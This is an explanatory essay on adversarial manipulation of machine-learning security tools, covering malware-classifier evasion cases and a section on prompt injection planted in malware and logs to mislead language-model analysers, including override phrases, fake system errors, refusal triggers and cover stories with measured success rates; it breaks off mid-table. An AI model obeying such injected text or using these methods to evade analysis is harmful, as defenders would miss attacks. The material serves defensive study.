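# Adversarial Manipulation of AI Security Systems and the Case for Continuous Audit

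## Machine-learning defences and how they change in use

A machine-learning defence is a security tool that makes decisions using a model fitted to data. Examples include spam filters and programs that detect malicious files or watch a network for intruders. More recently, security teams have begun using language models to help analyse threats. Attackers manipulate these tools mainly by altering the items the tools examine or by corrupting the data they learn from.

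In an audit, someone answerable for the verdict assesses a system against stated criteria and records the evidence. Both the tools and the attacks keep changing, so a defence that passed its audit in March may be a different system by June, or the same system facing different attacks. The proposed solution is continuous audit, in which the auditor collects and judges the evidence again throughout use, on a schedule or whenever the system changes.

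In a survey for Mimecast's *The State of Human Risk 2026* (2026), 55% of 2,500 IT and IT-security decision makers reported that their organisations used AI-powered tools for threat detection and real-time monitoring. IT Brew, a trade news site, reported 46% for the year before. The survey was conducted in nine countries in November and December 2025, and covered only organisations with more than 250 employees. The 55% figure deserves some caution because Mimecast is a cybersecurity company and presents it as a gap to close. "AI-powered" could also cover both an old spam filter and a new language model.

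Spam filters separate unwanted mail from wanted mail, and malware classifiers separate malicious files from harmless ones. Network anomaly detectors start from a statistical picture of normal traffic and flag departures from it. Language models do work that used to need a human reader, such as scanning source code for flaws and triaging alerts, which means ranking them by urgency and setting the harmless ones aside. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a group of language-model agents that triage alerts together, cites an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. Wrongly closing an alert is more serious than misfiling an email, because a person may never see the alert.

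### From item to action

To check a Windows program that arrives as an email attachment, security software first reduces the file to features, which are measurable properties that a model can use. EMBER, a public dataset from 2017, defines eight groups of features, including header fields, imported functions, text strings and a count of how often each byte value occurs. These features are static, meaning that the defender extracts them without running the file. The defender can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and log the processes it starts, the files it deletes and the registry settings it changes. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) notes that static features take few resources to extract but are easier for malware authors to alter.

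A model then turns the features into a score. A gradient-boosted decision tree, a common choice for static features, does this by adding up numbers from many small trees of yes-or-no questions. The defender sets a threshold on the score and decides whether to block, quarantine, alert an analyst to, or let through the files on each side of it. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

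Trident, a malware detector built by Saul and colleagues, shows how many human choices go into such a pipeline. They gave Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a Google language model, the sandbox logs of 4,307 known malware samples and prompted it to write detection rules. It produced 13,998. Saul and colleagues kept the 8,648 that ran properly and matched none of the 7,006 harmless files from the same month, then grouped near-duplicates into clusters. A new file counts as benign if it matches no rule and malicious if it matches more than six clusters. The language model reviews anything in between. They chose six because they were most concerned about false alarms, and a lower cut-off would have labelled more files malicious without that review. The full system takes a majority vote among the rules, a decision tree over static features and the language model's direct reading of the log.

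Tom Gould, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, recommends that email teams use risk scoring to send highly suspicious messages to a human reviewer. How practical this is depends on how many messages the scoring flags.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A defence's miss rate is the share of malicious items that it passes as harmless, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as malicious. Researchers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. The two rates have different denominators, and in security the numbers of malicious and harmless items differ enormously.

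Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Most people would call that an excellent detector. One day's output looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

An analyst who opens one of these alerts at random has slightly less than a 1% chance of finding an attack. In general, if π is the share of events that are malicious, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is genuine is

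π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

With π at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A detector that missed nothing would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise it to about 50%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that the rate a useful detector needs may be unattainably low.

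By the same arithmetic, a good laboratory result can be useless in practice. Saul and colleagues had Gemini classify 500 malicious and 500 harmless behaviour logs. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless files, so more than nine in ten flags in that evenly split sample were correct. At those rates, the stream of 10 million would produce about 96 true alerts and some 880,000 false ones. Saul and colleagues rejected the method as impractical on its own because harmless files so heavily outnumber malicious ones in real feeds.

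Counts from working security teams look much like the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement from one security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. The other alerts were more useful than that figure suggests. About 27% of the alerts were attack attempts that had not led to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business justification. These numbers come from one site, and they do not give a false-alarm rate because they count only alerts, not all events.

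Human inspection is therefore scarce. If each of the 10,099 alerts in the worked example took five minutes, inspecting one day's alerts would take about 105 eight-hour shifts. Real teams leave much of the queue unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision. Teams with more alerts than they can read have good reason to raise thresholds, silence noisy rules and let software close alerts, all of which change the defence.

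The scarcity of attacks also makes a tool's misses harder to measure than its false alarms. Analysts discover false alarms by opening alerts and finding nothing, but missed attacks never enter the queue. In the example, the one missed malicious event is among almost 10 million that passed, and an analyst checking those events at random would go through about five million on average before reaching it. A security team can therefore track its false-alarm rate fairly well from day to day, but it learns about its miss rate only by testing with known attacks or discovering a breach.

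### How a defence changes

Both error rates belong to a particular defence facing particular traffic. Either can move after deployment, in five ways.

Scheduled retraining is the most orderly way to update these defences. Experts label recent samples, and engineers add them to the training data, refit the model, perhaps every month, and replace the old version. Saul and colleagues used a monthly-updated classifier as one of their baselines, and they count expert labelling among the main costs of running such a system. Each retrained model has its own error rates, but it also has a date and a version number that an auditor can attach a verdict to.

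Continuous learning from incoming data makes that record less clear. A spam filter that adjusts its weights each time a user marks a message as junk changes slightly over the course of a day. Anyone who can send it mail or mark messages as junk can also influence its training, which allows poisoning, the corruption of the data or feedback from which a defence learns.

An outside supplier may change a model that a defence relies on. Trident, for example, depends on Gemini to write its rules and settle doubtful cases. If Google altered or withdrew Gemini, the verdicts on doubtful files could change without anyone at the defending organisation editing any code, and the organisation's change log would contain no record of the change.

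Changes to prompts, rules or stored memory can alter a defence even when its model stays the same. A prompt is the standing instruction that a language model receives with each case, and memory is the notes an agent carries over from earlier cases. False alarms are the most common reason for changing detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts that a rule produces, from narrowing, which permanently rewrites the rule. For example, an analyst tired of alerts about the nightly backup may write an exception for anything that copies files in bulk at two in the morning. This shortens the queue, but an intruder who does the same at that hour now goes unreported.

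In the fifth case, the model and rules stay the same, but employees adopt new software and malware authors rewrite their programs. This causes drift, a change over time in the inputs a defence receives or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Saul and colleagues describe drift as a pervasive problem in malware detection, where classifiers that score very well at validation tend to lose accuracy once in service.

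Procedures triggered by a change request will detect a scheduled retraining or an edited prompt if staff record it. They will miss drift and may miss a supplier's update. Detecting these requires measuring how the defence behaves.

### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that an already trained defence lets it through.

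An attacker's knowledge matters most when judging whether a test was hard enough. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design, and a thorough white-box test also gives the attacker knowledge of any protections around the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit items and observe the results. Gray-box attackers range between the two. They might, for instance, know which features a classifier uses but not its parameters, which is realistic in malware detection because EMBER's feature definitions are public.

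Black-box access is often enough to attack a security system. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker with only an ordinary user's access can send probing messages to a deployed spam filter, note which ones it accepts, and build further attacks around those. Similarly, according to Saul and colleagues, malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing flags the file.

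White-box tests assume a more knowledgeable attacker than most defenders will meet, and Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a check against the worst case. Sethi and colleagues invoke an older argument, Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century maxim from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. The maxim suits a defence that stays in service for years, because attackers who probe it learn more over time, although retraining makes some of what they have learned out of date.

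### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

People use these three words loosely, but the differences between them affect how far a safety claim can be trusted. A one-off evaluation measures one version on one set of test items at one time. The 8.8% false-alarm rate, for example, comes from testing a preview release of Gemini on 1,000 behaviour logs, with files that first appeared in 2020 or earlier. It may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how another model would perform or to results on this year's malware.

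Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, meant to reveal change or failure. A team might chart the number of alerts per day, the spread of scores, or the share of alerts that analysts close as false. Sethi and colleagues explain its purpose by contrasting two schools of security research. Proactive researchers try to increase the effort an attacker must spend before a defence fails, and they treat the contest as settled at deployment. Reactive researchers try to shorten the time it takes the defender to notice an attack and repair the model. Monitoring serves the second aim, but it only produces signals, and nobody is obliged to act on them unless someone has a duty to read them.

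An audit adds criteria, a record and an accountable person to evaluation and monitoring. A criterion might be that the current version misses no more than 2% of malware first seen in the past 90 days, at a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. The auditor can use evaluations and monitoring logs as evidence, but must state whether the system meets the criterion and take responsibility for that judgement. In a continuous audit, the auditor repeats the judgement regularly, and a pass expires unless new evidence supports it.

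Current practice falls short of continuous audit. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, 64% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. The survey had 804 qualified respondents and covered AI tools of all kinds, including security products. The figures cover checks before deployment, so even the 40% may include organisations that never test a tool again once it is in service.

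## Evasion: disguising an attack so that a detector passes it

Evasion is a search under constraints. The attacker wants a version of a malicious item that scores as harmless, costs no more to make than they are willing to pay, and still does its malicious work. Let z be the original item, φ(z) its list of feature values, s the detector's score and t the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The attacker looks for a changed item z′ for which

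s(φ(z′)) < t,  c(z, z′) ≤ B,  and  M(z′) = 1.

Here c measures the resources the change requires, B is the attacker's budget, and M(z′) = 1 means the changed item still works as an attack. The budget may be hours of work, a number of edits, or the number of trial submissions an attacker can make before someone notices. Without the condition M(z′) = 1, the problem would be trivial, since an empty file gets past any malware detector.

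### A spam filter with three features

Take an invented spam filter that counts the links in a message (x₁), the uses of the word "prize" (x₂) and the words typical of office mail (x₃). It computes

s = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5x₃

and sends the message to the junk folder if s is 4 or more. A spam message with two links, one "prize" and two office words scores 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, so the spammer has to bring the score down by more than 2.

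*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a linear cost function, which multiplies the size of the change in each feature by that feature's cost per unit and adds the results. Suppose the cost is 5 for removing a link, because the attacker makes money from the links, 4 for removing "prize", and 0.5 for adding an office word.

| Change | New score | Cost | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
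| Remove one link | 4 | 5 | Junk |
| Remove "prize" | 3 | 4 | Inbox |
| Add five office words | 3.5 | 2.5 | Inbox |

A spammer with a budget of 3 adds the office words and leaves the sales pitch alone.

The defender could respond by halving the weight on office words to 0.25. The original message now scores 6.5, and getting it through takes eleven added words, at a cost of 5.5. The lowest-cost way past the filter is to remove "prize" for 4, which is over the spammer's budget. But a harmless newsletter with three links and six office words, which used to score 3 and reach the inbox, now scores 4.5 and goes to junk. The change lowers the miss rate under attack but causes more false alarms.

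### Feature space and problem space

Adding a word to an email changes a word count and little else. Programs are much harder to adjust, for reasons that *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes. The paper calls the set of real objects, such as emails or programs, the problem space, and the set of feature vectors the feature space. The map φ turns a program into a feature vector, but in general nobody can reverse it. An attacker may work out that a vector with two fewer suspicious imports and one more web address would pass, and still have no working program that produces it. Researchers who attack image classifiers largely avoid this difficulty because they can change each pixel independently.

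Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack. First, the attacker is limited to changes that can be made automatically. Adding code to a program is usually safe, but deleting code may break it. Second, the changed program must behave as before, which they check with tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Third, the program must look plausible to a human analyst. Fourth, the disguise must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of redundant code, before the defender extracts the features.

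Meeting these constraints has side effects. To gain the feature that comes with a call to an ordinary system function, the attacker must also add valid parameters and supporting code, which bring features of their own. If x is the original feature vector and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the new program has the vector x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. For software, the attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the detector's score.

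Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector would fool the classifier. They also prove that such a change guarantees a real attack if the attacker knows how to produce any permitted feature change in a working object. A successful attack on feature vectors therefore shows that a real attack may be possible, but someone still has to find out whether a working program can be made with those features. A failed attack on feature vectors is reassuring only if the tester set the limits on permitted changes correctly.

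Their own experiment shows how badly misleading those limits can be. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an Android app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had complete knowledge of each classifier. The attack copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the added code never ran. This left the malicious behaviour unchanged but moved the static features closer to those of harmless apps.

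Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. For every malicious app that the classifier detected and their tools could process, they produced a version that evaded the classifier. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed, and the researchers attributed these crashes to bugs in a research prototype. They installed and ran the altered apps on an emulator to check that the apps still worked, but did not explore every function.

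Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, missed more malware even when no one was trying to evade it. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so the miss rate rose from about 10% to 31%, though the false-alarm rates at those settings may also have differed. Sec-SVM did force attackers to change more features, but this hindered them little because one transplanted piece of code can add many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded DREBIN. Earlier researchers had overstated Sec-SVM's strength by measuring it by the number of features changed.

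### From spam filters to a commercial antivirus product

Spammers were disguising their messages before researchers had a theory of evasion. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that a classifier can deteriorate rapidly after deployment as its adversary learns to defeat it, and that defenders could only keep rebuilding it by hand. They modelled the contest as a game and computed the best classifier against an adversary who also plays optimally. In their spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the ordinary way.

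Lowd and Meek objected that this model gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied what an attacker could learn about it. Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested attacks in which spammers add words typical of legitimate mail. A passive attacker picks the words without feedback, while an active one sends test messages and sees which arrive. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts Lowd and Meek's finding that random or merely common words were ineffective against a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence word by word. Words common in English but uncommon in spam worked much better, and about 150 of them could be enough to get a message past the filter.

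A linear filter gives each feature the same weight in every message. In a non-linear model, such as a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and earlier work had suggested that this made malware detectors harder to evade. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature affects the score. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, corrects the result to stay within the permitted changes, recalculates the gradient and repeats. They found that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade this way. A later survey of PDF attacks, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits them with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable.

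In July 2019 the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber demonstrated a good-word attack on CylancePROTECT, a leading commercial antivirus program owned by BlackBerry. The program scored files with a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers studied a copy of the product and found that text from a popular game pushed its scores strongly towards "harmless". Adding that text to a malicious file usually got it through, with no change to the malicious code. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week.

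The reported success rate varies by source. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that about 84% of 384 malicious files evaded detection, and Skylight Cyber reached 88.54% with a stronger variant. The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives 50% from Cylance's internal tests and describes the attacker's effort as low whichever figure is used. The Skylight researchers also ran altered files on a virtual machine, and the active antivirus did not block them.

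Efforts to reduce false alarms seem to have created the weakness. The product contained exceptions for certain families of legitimate software, including the game, and Skylight guessed that Cylance had then retrained the model to accept them, which left it biased towards their text. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the bias was there for a reason, and that removing it without bringing back the false alarms could not be simple.

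BlackBerry Cylance (2019) initially confirmed that the technique could bypass the product's anti-malware component and promised a fix within days. On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, the company disputed the word "universal", saying that the technique bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It had added tamper checks to feature extraction, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The fix already applied to files scored in the cloud, and an update for customers' machines was to follow.

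The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the published strings and make similar tricks take more work to find. It doubted the patch did more, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits an attacker more than the inputs in those fields do. Skylight reported in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not verify the fix in the business edition.

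### Testing a detector that adapts to drift

BlackBerry Cylance's statement also said that its models were "living" and needed periodic retraining. Regular retraining keeps a detector current but does not necessarily make it harder to evade. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to be updated monthly.

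AdvDA converts each program into an image and trains on a large set of older labelled samples and a small set of recent ones. One part of the network extracts features, another classifies the file, and a third predicts whether the sample is old or new. Training favours features that make old and new samples hard for the third part to distinguish, so that the classifier can apply what it learned from old malware to new malware. In the experiment, the older samples dated from March to May 2024. For each of the five months from July to November, Li and colleagues retrained the detector with 500 samples from that month and tested it on samples from the next. They set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

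They attacked it in two ways. The white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient step by step, as Biggio and colleagues did, with a cap on how far each pixel may change. The cap was 2/255 of the brightness range in the weaker version and 8/255 in the stronger one. The black-box attack, MalGuise, changes the program itself. It tries changes to the order in which the instructions run that preserve the program's function, and chooses among them using only the detector's score.

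Without any defence, PGD succeeded 100% of the time in every month and at both strengths, and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time on average. PGD, the white-box attack, alters the image, and nobody built a working program to match, so its success rate is less alarming than it looks. Pierazzi and colleagues would call it a feature-space attack. MalGuise, the black-box attack, does alter programs, but its low success rate depends heavily on this particular detector. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower here because AdvDA's image-based network smooths over small local changes.

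Their defence was adversarial training, in which the defender disguises training samples as an attacker would and teaches the model to classify them correctly anyway. In its standard form the defender chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label, L is the penalty for a wrong answer and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step looks for the most damaging disguise of each sample, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. The defender has to choose Δ in advance.

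Li and colleagues count the undefended detector as one of nine defence configurations. Of the other eight, they trained six on PGD changes, using three recipes at two strengths, and two on programs altered by MalGuise. For all eight, they disguised the recent samples, but what they did to the older ones varied. The table gives results for the undefended detector and four of the others, averaged over the monthly windows and false-alarm settings.

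| Disguises used in training | Weaker PGD succeeds | Stronger PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Undisguised malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weaker PGD, old and recent samples | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Stronger PGD, old and recent samples | about 1% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent samples only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
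| MalGuise, old and recent samples | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The abstract reports that the defences reduced the success rates of the two attacks to "as low as 3.2% and 5.1%". The 3.2% is for the weaker PGD attack on a model trained against that same attack. Against the stronger version, the same model let through 75.9%, and the best result from any model was 12.1%.

Training against one attack method did not reliably protect the detector against the other. Both MalGuise-trained models still failed against PGD every time. The PGD-trained models did about as well against MalGuise as the undefended detector, some slightly better and some slightly worse. PGD makes tiny changes to every pixel, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to the kind of change it was trained on, but can leave it as sensitive as before to other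 kinds.

The same difference probably explains why disguising the older training samples helped with PGD but hurt with MalGuise. PGD makes similar changes to every file, so training on disguised old malware also helped the detector catch disguised new malware. The weaker attack succeeded 28.6% of the time when the older samples were left undisguised, compared with 3.2% when they were disguised. MalGuise's changes are specific to each program. Training on disguised old programs added two percentage points of protection, but the resulting model caught fewer than a third of undisguised malicious files.

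The model with the lowest attack success rate may still miss most disguised malware, because that rate excludes malware the model misses even without a disguise. If MalGuise's success rate against each detector held for all the malware that detector normally catches, the undefended detector would catch about 61% of disguised files and the model trained on recent MalGuise samples 66%. The model with the lowest attack success rate would catch 30%, half as many as the undefended detector. These are rough estimates, because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on files that all nine models detected, between 54 and 541 for each month and threshold. Those are the most clearly malicious files, and less clear-cut ones may be easier to disguise.

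Lost detection matters more than computing time. The most demanding defence took 77 times as long as ordinary training, with almost all of that time spent disguising old samples. Most security companies could manage the 18 hours a month this takes, but few could sell a detector that misses 69% of malware.

### Adversarial training and layered detection as replies

Adversarial training works when the defender has guessed the attacker's method. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training protected detectors against three attacks that rewrite a program's bytes, but newer attacks such as MalGuise alter the program's control flow instead. Training on recent MalGuise samples is still worthwhile. It cut that attack's success by more than half, left detection of ordinary malware almost unchanged and added about half an hour to each update. Defenders who can name the attacks they expect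 should probably train against them routinely, and publish the attack and its strength next to the success rate.

Another defense is a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can only raise the suspicion score, so padding a file with harmless material doesn't help the attacker. This would have blocked both the Cylance bypass and the Android attack in the form described above. Pierazzi and colleagues report that in earlier work on Windows malware, this approach reduced detection by 13% on average, produced many false alarms, and required people to select the features by hand. They also suspect that an attacker could evade it by inserting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

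Layered detection is meant to make an attacker fool several different mechanisms at once. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add checks in the network or the mail server. Skylight's researchers also argued for a hybrid. The case for layering is strongest when the layers use different evidence. Padding a file with text or with code that never runs changes its static features but not its behaviour, so a detector that uses behaviour logs, like part of Saul and colleagues' Trident, still gets the same evidence. Attackers also have methods against behavioural detectors, and text inside the file may mislead a layer that uses a language model.

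Extra layers of detection help only if they can overrule a mistaken verdict. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product included signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine-learning verdict took precedence. That may be why the altered files could run on a machine where the product was active.

Li and colleagues propose combining a PGD-trained detector with a MalGuise-trained one and flagging a file if either one flags it. They have not built this system. An attacker would need a single disguise that gets past both detectors, which should be harder to find, though nobody has measured how much harder. If each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items and their mistakes are independent, the pair would wrongly flag almost 1% of them. In the earlier example of 10 million events a day, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms instead of 50,000.

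## Misleading text aimed at language models that analyse threats

A language model that examines a file reads all the text in it, so an attacker can add text that the model mistakes for an instruction or that leads it to the wrong conclusion. This technique, called prompt injection, is an easy way to evade a security tool. A comment in a script, for example, never runs, so an attacker can add one without risk of breaking the malicious code.

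### Evidence and instructions in one stream

When an analyst asks a model whether a script is malicious, the model receives the tool's standing prompt, the question and the script as one sequence of text. If it doesn't keep the question and the script firmly apart, it may follow a line in the script that reads like a command. Fetterman (2026) describes this weakness in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for Talos, Cisco's threat research group.

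Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports the UK National Cyber Security Centre's view that defenders should not expect an equivalent fix for language models. Current models only predict the next piece of text and do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so some of the risk may never go away.

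Logs, like files, can contain text written by an attacker. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the browser name the visitor's software supplies, and the visitor can set both. The log of a failed login includes whatever username the visitor typed. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker can put an attempted break-in and a message to the model in the same request, and the defender's logging will deliver both to the model. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the internal network.

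### What attackers have tried

Attackers have used at least four kinds of misleading text: false reassurance, direct orders to the model, fake system errors, and requests meant to provoke a safety refusal. Researchers have also tested a plausible cover story that gives the model no instruction.

FRUITSHELL, a short script from 2025, begins with a two-line comment telling AI systems that the file only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers. It connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and accepts commands over that connection. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, but Google's threat researchers reported it in active use.

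Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. The copying shows that attackers consider the comment worth adding, though adding two lines of text takes little effort. No security product is publicly known to have let FRUITSHELL through because of the comment.

"Skynet", a program that an anonymous user uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, contains text telling a language model to forget its earlier instructions and reply that it has found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet as a half-finished program that leaves some of its resources unused and only prints the data it steals. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both about two months old at the time. Neither followed the instruction, and there is no known case of Skynet fooling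 a product.

The fake system errors come from macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers. In *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The malware contains 38 fabricated messages about expired sessions, exhausted memory, full disks and repeated failures. The markers around them imitate the ones an analysis tool might use to organise its own prompt, so a model could mistake the messages for reports from the tool. SentinelLABS concluded that the attackers wanted the model to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

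SentinelLABS inferred the messages' purpose from their text and reported no test of whether they worked. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) nevertheless presents the attempt as a success, stating that the messages cause AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, enabling data theft. VirusTotal's static scanners did not flag the sample in June 2026, but SentinelLABS does not attribute this to the messages.

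GuardBreaker, which the antivirus company ESET made public in August 2026, relies on a model's safety training. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that installs further malware, and added a comment to the script asking for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) explains that the attackers hoped an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls this an attempt, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting identifies no model or product that it got past.

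Attackers also combine these methods. ESET cites malicious software packages in which other researchers found both fabricated system instructions and text meant to trigger a refusal. Another package contains a single phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before the model reaches the malicious part.

### A cover story without an order

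In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a way to give Windows malware a false identity. They added a small block of text to a part of the file that the computer never executes. The text presented the program as a self-test component of a real security product. Security products legitimately monitor keyboards, capture screens and inspect other programs, so this story explained functions that would otherwise make the file look suspicious. They also changed details such as the file's date and version number to match the story.

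Ordinary software extracted the text, metadata and imported functions from each file and passed them to a language model, which classified the file as malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. The model received one request per file, and the researchers fixed the cover story in advance, so they did not refine it by trial and error.

Before any tampering, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 Windows samples as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. When explicit commands to override the model's instructions replaced the story, it classified none of the 35 as benign, so a tester who had tried only commands would have concluded that the tool was safe.

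OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 altered files benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them below malicious and Claude rated 15 below malicious. These counts may overstate the attack's effect. Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of them only suspicious before the alteration. Any real downgrades would still help an attacker, because analysts usually open the most severe alerts first.

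The misleading text worked better when its story fit the malware. Calling the file an academic sample changed 40% of Gemini's malicious verdicts to benign, and calling it part of an authorised penetration test changed 51%. The security-product story changed 83%, without the adjusted dates and version numbers. That story worked less well on 40 Linux samples, many of which resembled programs that take over small internet-connected devices. Gemini classified 16 of the 40 as benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one below malicious and Claude rated three below malicious.

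These samples are small, and the researchers did not run the altered files to confirm that they still worked. They relied on having left the executable code unchanged, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than the emulator tests that Pierazzi and colleagues ran.

### Messages in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested three jobs that a security team might give a language model: labelling a log entry, summarising it, and recommending a response. They generated 200 artificial entries for each test condition, 120 of them malicious, and added misleading text to a field in each malicious entry that an attacker could control. They compared four kinds of text:

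- an order to ignore previous instructions
- a false claim that the security team had already approved the entry
- an imitation of the log's own layout, in which the entry appears to end and a benign verdict follows
- an order made to look like encoded data.

The plain order never produced a benign label, and the order disguised as encoded data failed on every job. With no defence in place, the false claim of approval got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign. The imitation layout got only 17% labelled benign but corrupted 96% of summaries. Those summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels in them, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed nearly all the failures.

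They then tried three defences. The first wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third used the tags without the filter and limited the model to a few permitted answers. The table gives the success rate of the most effective text for each job and the average over all texts and jobs.

| Defence | Best text, labels | Best text, summaries | Best text, recommendations | Average of all texts and jobs |
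|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
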